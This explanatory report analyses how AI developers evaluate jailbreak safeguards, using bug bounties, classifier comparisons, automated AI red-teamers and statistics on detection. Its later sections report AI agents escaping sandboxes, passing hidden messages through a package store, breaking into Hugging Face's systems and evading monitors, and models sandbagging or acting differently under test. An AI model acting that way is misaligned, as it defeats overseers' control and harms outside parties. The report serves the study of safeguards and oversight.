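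None of these tests included an attacker who could adapt. To test against such attackers, Anthropic ran another invitation-only bounty, which ended on 18 May, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The participants attacked the new classifiers, which Anthropic had placed in front of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The bounty and other red-teaming turned up several methods that extracted dangerous information. Most of the information was badly degraded, though the quality varied, and Anthropic had found a fix for each method. This test was the closest of all to the product that customers received, but the published account of it is only one short paragraph.

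Anthropic also tried to measure how useful a jailbreak would be to a novice, which a marking scheme can't show directly. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience of biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search, even though it got an extra day because of technical trouble at the start.

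This is the most direct evidence in the report that a successful jailbreak can still be of little use, but with only eight people per group, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Anthropic itself warned against assuming the result applies to other jailbreaks.

The last trial tested Anthropic's method of repairing a classifier, which is to retrain it on variations of known attacks. Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from the first test into an earlier and a later half and applied the method to the earlier half. Attacks from the later half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Splitting the data by date was sensible because companies have to defend against new attacks using data from old ones. However, both halves came from the same programme, and Anthropic acknowledged that the method works less well on attacks unlike those used in retraining. The method also raised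 the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

### Effort as a measure

Whether a safeguard passes a test depends partly on when the testers stop. The demonstration's classifiers failed a seven-day test but would have passed a five-day one. Testers can make results less arbitrary by recording how many hours or dollars a successful attack took. They can then compare successive versions of the safeguard, and compare the time or money an attack takes with what a likely attacker has.

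"Hours per attack" can be calculated in different ways. According to Anthropic, each of the four participants who cleared the demonstration needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. All the participants together spent about 3,700 hours, which is 925 hours per success, or 3,700 for the one jailbreak that Anthropic considered clearly universal. The larger figures include the time of everyone who failed, so they are useful for predicting how often a crowd of hobbyists will break the system. For a single skilled and determined attacker, the smaller figures are more relevant, and 33 hours is less than a normal working week.

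The same difference affects the pay. Anthropic's bounty in May 2025 offered between $1,500 and $26,000, and the company calculated that the top prize came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours. That rate is generous, but it assumes the person succeeds. At the demonstration's rate of 925 hours per success, the expected reward is about $28 an hour. In the first test, Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or roughly $20 an hour, and a good security researcher can probably earn more elsewhere.

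The hours spent finding a jailbreak also don't measure the effort of using it, because someone else can copy it from a public forum with almost no work. In the demonstration, however, the jailbreaks did not carry over easily from one question to the next. Participants who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale has four parts, each scored from zero to three: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. The first part matters most and limits the final rating, so a jailbreak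 that adds nothing to what an attacker could already do gets a low score even if it is easy to find. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the scale before then.

### Comparing four generations of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four of Anthropic's systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per query that attackers sent. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

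| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Customer traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
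| Two stages: a cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system: a check on the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is impressive, especially since refusals stayed very low. The evidence that the newest system is also the hardest to break is weaker, because it rests on one vulnerability. Had that system been no better than the oldest one, attackers sending 198,000 queries would have been expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Had it merely equalled the two-stage system, the chance would have been nearly half. (These figures treat queries as independent. One person's queries tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is greater.)

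Other test conditions also changed. The classifiers guarded different models, and for the last two systems Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks. It also gave attackers practice questions with marking schemes, which improved their submissions. Those changes should have made the later tests harder to pass, which counts in the newer systems' favour.

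The systems looked less secure when judged by time to discovery than by the rate of vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues found almost the same rate in the second and third systems, but the one universal jailbreak for the second took 100 hours to find, while high-risk vulnerabilities in the third took an average of 33 hours. The single vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, in a test that totaled an estimated 1,736 hours.

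### Bounties in 2026

Anthropic's programme now runs continuously. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers accepted participants free access to the company's most advanced model with its live classifiers, so the version they test is much closer to the released one. The top reward is $35,000. The questions cover only biology, so the programme provides no evidence about safeguards against chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

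OpenAI's bounties use a stricter rule. In the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), participants had to find one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would get $25,000, and a team that needed several prompts would get $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for a single prompt that got answers to five questions. Real attackers need not limit themselves to one prompt, so an unclaimed top prize doesn't show that the safeguards are hard to get around. However, OpenAI allowed for smaller awards for partial success.

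In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the programme into a permanent private one and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. An outsider who finds an exceptional flaw in OpenAI's ordinary software can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Finding the two kinds of flaw takes different skills, but some researchers have both and will choose the work that pays more.

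GPT-6 Astra is the model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. In the system card, a document released with the model, OpenAI stated that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. OpenAI based this claim on offline tests and on a programme in which internal and external testers attacked the model and OpenAI fixed what they found. Comparing a model with the previous one helps track progress, but a company also needs to know how long a capable attacker would take to break the new one.

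### When nobody gets through

A bug bounty can miss jailbreaks that exist, as happened with the two-stage system in the table. Attackers in the bounty sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Both groups attacked the same classifiers, so the bounty's result depended on who was attacking and what tools they had.

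Time also limits what these tests can find. The demonstration's participants spent an average of about 11 hours each, but those who cleared it needed at least 33, so most people stopped well short of the time anyone needed to succeed. Rewards also affect when people stop. Sharma and colleagues paid attackers as soon as they got answers half as detailed as the unguarded model's, and conceded that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

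A participant who knows no biology can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one and depends on the grader to find out. Real novices would have no grader, so in that respect the test is harder on the safeguard than a real attack by novices would be. A trained biologist working with a skilled jailbreaker would have less trouble judging the answers, but a programme that recruits mainly for jailbreaking experience may include few such pairs.

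The companies respond mainly by continuing to test. A permanent bounty lets new attackers try new ideas on the current version, and it gives people who find a jailbreak an alternative to selling it on a black market. Anthropic committed to watching for signs that universal jailbreaks were selling for more than its bounty paid, and to counting its active red-teamers. It would consider raising the rewards if it saw such signs or had too few active red-teamers. It also planned to run its monitoring on the bounty's traffic. Because it knows those users are attacking, it can check whether the monitoring detects them.

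These are good solutions to the problem of a single test with a fixed end date, but outsiders can't easily judge how well they work. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms for GPT-5.5 cover all findings. This secrecy is reasonable because a published jailbreak could help a real attacker. But the companies could still publish the number of active participants, the hours they spent and the number of successful attacks, as Anthropic did for its first test, without revealing how any attack worked.

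## Automated tests and AI attackers

Human red-teamers need weeks to test a safeguard, and each group attacks it differently, so it is hard to tell whether a new version is better than the last. Companies therefore also run automated tests, in which software sends the same requests to every version and counts the mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI have also built AI systems that invent attacks.

### Fixed test sets

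The simplest automated test uses a fixed list of requests, each labelled harmful or harmless. If a classifier blocks 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and 50 of 10,000 harmless ones, its false-negative rate is 5% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. Companies often report the detection rate instead, which is the share of harmful requests that the safeguard catches, or 95% in this example.

These rates depend on the list as much as on the classifier. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4, for example, blocked nearly all of one test set but only about two thirds of another. False-positive rates vary too, because advanced biology questions probably look much more like weapons work than most customers' requests do.

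Live traffic comes without labels, so a company needs another way to identify harmful conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each of its conversations just after responding. Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words. On Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

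Those percentages measure how often two AI systems agree. Imagine 100 harmful conversations, of which the stronger classifier flags 80. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or about 62. The comparison doesn't show how many of the other 20 self-assessment flags, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

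A company can also turn a past failure into a test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system alerted the security team in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them, and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI closed a known gap, but weaker evidence of how the monitoring will handle the next failure, because OpenAI already knew about this one when it expanded the monitoring. Kumari reports that OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable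 them.

### How much a perfect score proves

A safeguard that stops every attack in a test may still fail sometimes. As with withheld prompts, if it stops all 300 attacks in a test, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A safeguard that lets through a share *p* of attacks has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of stopping *n* in a row, and the upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large tests, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure would put the rate below about 0.1%.

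The calculation assumes that the testers drew their attacks independently and at random from those the safeguard will face. Automated tests rarely meet this condition, because software can turn a handful of ideas into thousands of examples. Anthropic's 10,000 or so examples of known jailbreaks, for instance, are based on 25 questions. Even if a classifier had blocked every example and Anthropic had picked the questions at random, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a weakness affecting more than about 11% of such questions.

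The 1% figure applies only to attacks like those tried, because nobody can randomly sample attacks that people have yet to invent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University, expects the problem to grow as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because each step adds new sources of variation.

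A 1% failure rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Banning the account after ten attempts would cut that to about 10%. When a classifier is already good, limiting attempts may add more protection than improving the classifier further.

### When layers miss the same cases

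Stacked safeguards protect much better if they miss different requests. Suppose that two layers each stop 90% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, the second layer lets through 10% of the 10% that got past the first:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

If two layers each stop 90% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, together they stop 99%. If both miss exactly the same requests, they stop only 90%, so ten times as many harmful requests get through.

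To tell these cases apart, a company has to run the second layer on requests that the first one missed, rather than test each layer separately. In Anthropic's first bounty test, adding an output classifier to an input classifier cut the share of successful queries from 2% to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three quarters of what got past the input classifier. That is useful protection, but the figure is based on attacks that people happened to try, and an attacker who understood both layers could look for requests that defeat them together.

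Self-assessment is particularly likely to miss the same attacks as the safeguard before it, because the same model writes the answer and then judges it. If a user persuades Claude that a dangerous request comes from a vaccine laboratory, Claude may also judge the whole conversation to be innocent. Zhang and colleagues found misuse with the technique, which suggests that its misses only partly overlap with those of other methods, but a company would have to measure the overlap for each kind of attack.

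### Rare harm and false alarms

Requests for help with a weapon are rare, which makes an alarm hard to interpret. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier detects 95% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On average it flags 9.5 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The share of flags that are real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.009, or about 1%.

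A reviewer would have to read roughly 106 flagged requests to find a harmful one. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise the share of flagged requests that are harmful to about 9%.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only blocks the answer, it inconveniences about 1,000 people in a million, which may be worth it to stop nine or ten dangerous requests. If it bans every flagged account, about 99% of the bans are mistakes.

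A second, stronger check can help. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. About nine real cases and ten false ones then remain, so nearly half of the confirmed flags are real. However, this works only if the second check can clear the harmless requests that the first one flagged, and both may flag a legitimate question about a dangerous virus.

Zhang and colleagues report a 1% false-positive rate, which would produce about 10,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations. Reviewers would depend heavily on the priority score to decide which flags to check. Self-assessment covers many kinds of misuse besides weapons, so real cases should be more common than in this example. But even if 1% of conversations were harmful and the method caught 78% of them, more than half of its flags would be false.

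### Refusal rates and single prompts

These calculations assume that the test counts the right thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) describes how tests can fail to do so. Anthropic says that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, they mean that it scored better on "a set of evals [evaluations] someone built".

Many developers count refusals, but a refusal can be the wrong response. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the paper on conversations about suicide, where a model that declines every question could score well and still leave a person in crisis without help. Anthropic discusses this as a matter of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants a model to help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational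 details, so it recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. A test that sorts users into good and bad would also miss the risk in some innocent requests, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

Tests that use single prompts miss harm that develops gradually. Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless unless it is read with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

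Testing a model over a whole conversation is much stricter than testing it on a single prompt. A model with a 2% chance of failing at each turn would pass a single-prompt test 98% of the time, but if the turns were independent, it would fail at least once in about 18% of ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18). The real figure could be higher, because a persistent user adapts to each refusal, or lower, because a model may refuse more often once it detects a suspicious pattern.

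Anthropic also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused that behavior. If a model protected by a classifier refuses 98% of harmful requests, the classifier may account for most of those refusals or almost none. To find out, testers have to run the same requests with the classifier off. Results can also change when a tester replaces multiple-choice questions with open ones or reorders the answer choices. Anthropic therefore wants developers to publish their test settings and the statistical uncertainty of their results.

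Companies increasingly use language models to grade the answers. According to Kumari, Anthropic says these graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own company. A grader may also pass a response because it includes a warning, even when dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts. Agreement can be modest. On TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark from August 2026, the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. But TASTE concerns research proposals in AI safety, and grading a chemistry answer against a list of known details may be much easier.

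A model can also score well because it saw the questions in training or found a shortcut to a passing grade. New and varied questions help with both problems, but they make scores harder to compare from year to year. A company could keep one set of questions fixed for comparison and write a new set for each model.

### AI systems as attackers

Unlike a fixed test, a human attacker can reword a refused request and try again. AI attackers can now do this too. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that OpenAI built by self-play. The company had a language model with no hacking training attack several other models, which tried to defend themselves. Over many rounds, the attacker learned which attacks worked and the defenders learned to resist them. The exercises imitated tasks that a deployed model might do, such as browsing the web, reading email and editing code.

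OpenAI's researchers particularly value the persistence of GPT-Red, the AI attacker. When it found a new kind of attack, it tried many versions to find the most efficient one for each situation. OpenAI claims that GPT-Red also came up with kinds of attack the researchers had never seen.

GPT-Red mostly practised prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or other text so that a model reading it will do something its user does not want. Stopping a user from getting help with a weapon is a different problem, so a model's success against GPT-Red is only indirect evidence about its safeguards on biology or chemistry.

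OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and called the model its most robust release yet. The improvement may be general, or it may cover only the kinds of attack GPT-Red uses. The same uncertainty applies to a classifier retrained on known prompts, although an attacker that keeps learning should be harder to memorise than a list of prompts. A fair test would use an attacker that the model had never faced.

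### Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounty

Anthropic has made the most direct public comparison between automated and human attackers. On 19 February 2026 it set a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming", to be met by 1 January 2027. The goal is now listed in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed or changed. Anthropic worried that it might face attackers more sophisticated than its bug bounty and other tests could simulate, and it wanted to stay ahead even of state-sponsored groups with large teams attacking its safeguards.

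Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. It expected the method to involve a lot of automation. Anthropic would judge its own success in a report, based on whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's, with no numerical threshold. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

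Anthropic concluded that it had passed its own test, recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and announced the result on 19 October. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties that Anthropic ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The system and the bounty participants worked on the same eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, making 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

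The design has two strengths. It compared the system with the best human submission in each pair, rather than the average one, so the system could face a different person's best work on every question. It also gave both sides the same questions and classifiers, unlike Anthropic's earlier comparison between four generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 pairs, which is unlikely to be luck even though the pairs overlap. They contain only eight questions, and an attack that worked on one classifier may well have helped with the next.

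The announcement omits much of what is needed to judge the size of the achievement. The February goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic gives the number of wins but not the scores, so the system may have won narrowly or by a wide margin. It also does not say how many people took part in the bounties or how much computing the system used. "Weeks to months" is calendar time, and most bounty participants attack in their spare hours, while a company can run many copies of an automated system day and night.

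More important, the announcement doesn't specify what information the system had. Bounty participants see a classifier from the outside, but an internal system might have access to the classifier's scores or to successful attacks from earlier bounties. Such access would be sensible for finding weaknesses, but it would change what the result means. If the system had learned from human submissions, for example, Anthropic might still need people to supply new ideas.

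The measure also rewards the best answer to each question, which is not quite the "collective" ability named in the goal. If ten people found ten different weaknesses, and a machine found one weakness but exploited it better than any of them, the machine would win every comparison, even though engineers would learn more from the people. Counting the distinct weaknesses each side found would show whether this had happened.

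Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account. In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) explains that it removes some details from the public version to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. It gives the full version to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep the attacks secret, but it hardly applies to the number of participants or the computing cost.

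Even a complete account of the contest would not show how well the classifiers held up, because an attacker can beat the best human submission with either a dangerous answer or one that is slightly more detailed but still useless. A stronger attacker also makes old results less reassuring, since a classifier that withstood a summer of human attacks may fall to the system in two days. A hostile state with a capable model could presumably build something similar. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

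### OpenAI's tests of its own containment

AI attackers can also test the environments where companies train and study their models. Tests in these environments can cause harm because researchers often switch off the usual safeguards to see what a model can do. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and began real-time monitoring of the web-search tests that still needed it.

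OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It used the pause to attack its own defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models to "red-team the boundaries". According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), teams of agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure. They received code, configuration details and goals such as reaching an outside server, crossing an internal security boundary or passing information between environments that should have been separate. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens.

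OpenAI had already cut its training systems off from the live internet and given its models a stored copy of the web, but it kept some connections to services for logging, authentication and measurement. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that its agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". The agents also found ways to escape their virtual machines, and ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI fixed what it could, passed fixes to the makers of the affected software and resumed training on 1 October.

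OpenAI's overall conclusion, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), is that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". There may still have been routes that were hard to exploit or that the monitors would have noticed. The containment therefore depends partly on the monitoring, and on a person or system stopping the run after an alert. TechCentral.ie reports OpenAI's claim that its monitors currently catch every attempt to get round security, but OpenAI can count only the attempts it knows about.

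Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. This could mean that few flaws remained or that the agents had run out of new attacks to try. Testing with a stronger or different attacker could show which explanation is right. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today. It has set aside computing power to keep testing and has made large-scale tests part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

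Outsiders can check some of these findings. The agents discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions on 21 October, and researchers at the security company Imperva reported the next day that they had exploited the flaw in an affected product. This is good evidence that OpenAI's agents can find serious faults, but much weaker evidence of how many they missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review and had not verified the company's repairs.

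### Shared blind spots

AI attackers avoid several weaknesses of human testing. They can attack every new version of a safeguard, run overnight and repeat an attack exactly, and companies don't lose them to staff turnover. The Brotli flaw and the 23 wins over bounty participants also suggest that they do more than recombine what people already know.

The main danger is that the attacker, the safeguard and the grader may all be built from the same model. Suppose the model that writes training examples for Anthropic's classifiers has no information about an unusual way of making a toxin. It won't write examples of that method. If the attacker and grader are built from the same model, the attacker won't generate prompts about the method, and the grader may not recognise a correct answer. All three would perform well in a test, but a chemist who knew the method could get past the classifier.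 This resembles the problem of two safeguard layers missing the same cases, but here the test misses them too.

Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has seen its models do this in some scenarios and thinks it may happen more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also thinks a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, because someone instructed it to or for its own reasons. An AI attacker could in principle hold back in the same way, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

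Even very large tests are harder to interpret if a model may realise it is being tested. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, which is too many for a human team to review by hand in a reasonable time. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of flags can fall because a model misbehaves less, because it misbehaves in ways the monitor doesn't recognise, or because it realises that it is in a simulation. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that awareness of testing limits what such results show.

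Companies can reduce these risks by using attackers and graders built on another developer's models, and by having human experts grade a sample of the answers. They can also plant known weaknesses in a copy of the system and count how many the attacker finds. An attacker that finds 18 of 20 is at least not failing on purpose, though the people who choose the weaknesses may also overlook some kinds.

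Using humans and machines together also makes it possible to estimate what both have missed, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that an automated system finds 40 weaknesses, a human team working separately finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The machine has found half of the humans' weaknesses. If it has also found half of all the weaknesses that exist, there are

40 × 20 / 10 = 80.

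The two lists contain 50 different weaknesses, so about 30 of the estimated 80 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If people and machines tend to find the same easy weaknesses and miss the same hard ones, the lists will overlap more than independent searches would, and the true total will be higher than 80.

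## Misuse and containment failures in practice

Some weaknesses that tests miss are discovered only when an attacker or an AI agent exploits them. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of several such failures, in which customers misused a released model or a model escaped the environment meant to contain it during testing or training. In nearly every case, the company had believed its safeguards were working.

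### An espionage campaign run through Claude

To find misuse that spreads over days or across several accounts, a company has to review its logs and track the people behind suspicious activity. This work is called threat intelligence, and Anthropic has a dedicated team for it.

In September 2025 Anthropic uncovered a cyber espionage campaign by a group it named GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

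Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and Claude accepted this. The group's software also divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate one at a time, which left little evidence of an attack for a safeguard that judges each request separately. In the auditors' terms, this looks like a failure of design, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a safeguard was switched off.

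Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it ran before the company detected it. It probably ran for more than a few hours, because Claude kept track of work over sessions that spanned several days, and there was evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams after getting the intelligence it wanted. The missing start date matters more for judging the detection system than the ten days of investigation do, because the attackers could work undisturbed until they were detected.

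Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers and expanding detection to cover the new pattern. It also began prototyping a system to spot autonomous attacks early. The obvious test of the improved detection would have been to replay the campaign, but Anthropic did not report a result.

The attackers were hindered by Claude's errors, which were not a safeguard, and would have been better served by a more reliable model. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

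### Why undetected misuse leaves no count

A company can count only the misuse it detects. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and threat reports, lists 37 group designations under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The report would look the same whether Anthropic had detected half of about 74 active groups or a tenth of 370. A longer list next year could mean more misuse or better detection.

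Serious misuse is too rare to measure well by reading a random sample of conversations, even though the estimate would be unbiased. At the previous section's rate of 10 harmful requests in a million, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain a harmful one less than 10% of the time. Reviewers might also fail to recognise a harmful request, because each of GTG-1002's requests looked legitimate by itself.

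Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. Estimating the total number of misuse cases from two overlapping lists, as biologists do with fish populations, would require a second list. Victims could in principle supply it, but an organisation that discovers an intruder may not know whether the intruder used an AI model, let alone which company's.

### Reviewing conversations that nobody stores

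Zero data retention agreements with some business customers also limit log review. Under these agreements, Anthropic does not store the customers' inputs or outputs except to comply with the law or combat misuse, though it does keep the results from its safety classifiers. Analysts can therefore see, for example, that an account has set off 40 alarms in a week, but if the text was not stored, they can't read the conversations to find out whether the alarms were false or what the classifier missed.

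Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that effective detection requires linking activity across time and accounts, and therefore retaining data. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5, effective 9 June 2026. This changed nothing for ordinary consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Thirty days is fairly short for espionage. If an operation ran for two months before anyone noticed, a simple 30-day rule would already have deleted the records of its first month.

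Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, could not accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. Anthropic backed away from it in September after they objected, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the relevant data in cloud storage that the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. If a conversation needs human review, someone who works for the customer does it, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. OpenAI announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August.

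This is a reasonable compromise if an outsider has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer then wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model. An attacker who spreads an operation over several customers' accounts is also harder to find when each customer reviews only its own part.

The rollout also left a temporary gap. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases, and that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until it reached them.

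### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hacking tests run with many of the usual safeguards off, so almost everything depends on the sandbox.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running such a test, ExploitGym, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had no direct internet connection and could fetch software only from Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Other controls restricted outgoing traffic, and a monitoring tool looked for suspicious activity.

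OpenAI had assumed that the agents could not get out through the package store, but they did, by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. They also left each other messages in the store, so one agent's discovery soon helped others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for answers to the test.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record also reports that when Hugging Face's security team asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack, safety filters blocked the requests, and the team had to use an open model on its own computers.

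OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. As far as the published timeline shows, OpenAI's monitoring never detected the break-in at Hugging Face.

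OpenAI could have found the problem much sooner. Agents first reached the internet through the package store on 26 May, and around that time an internal team saw some of the messages and unauthorised access. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to post messages and as a route through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

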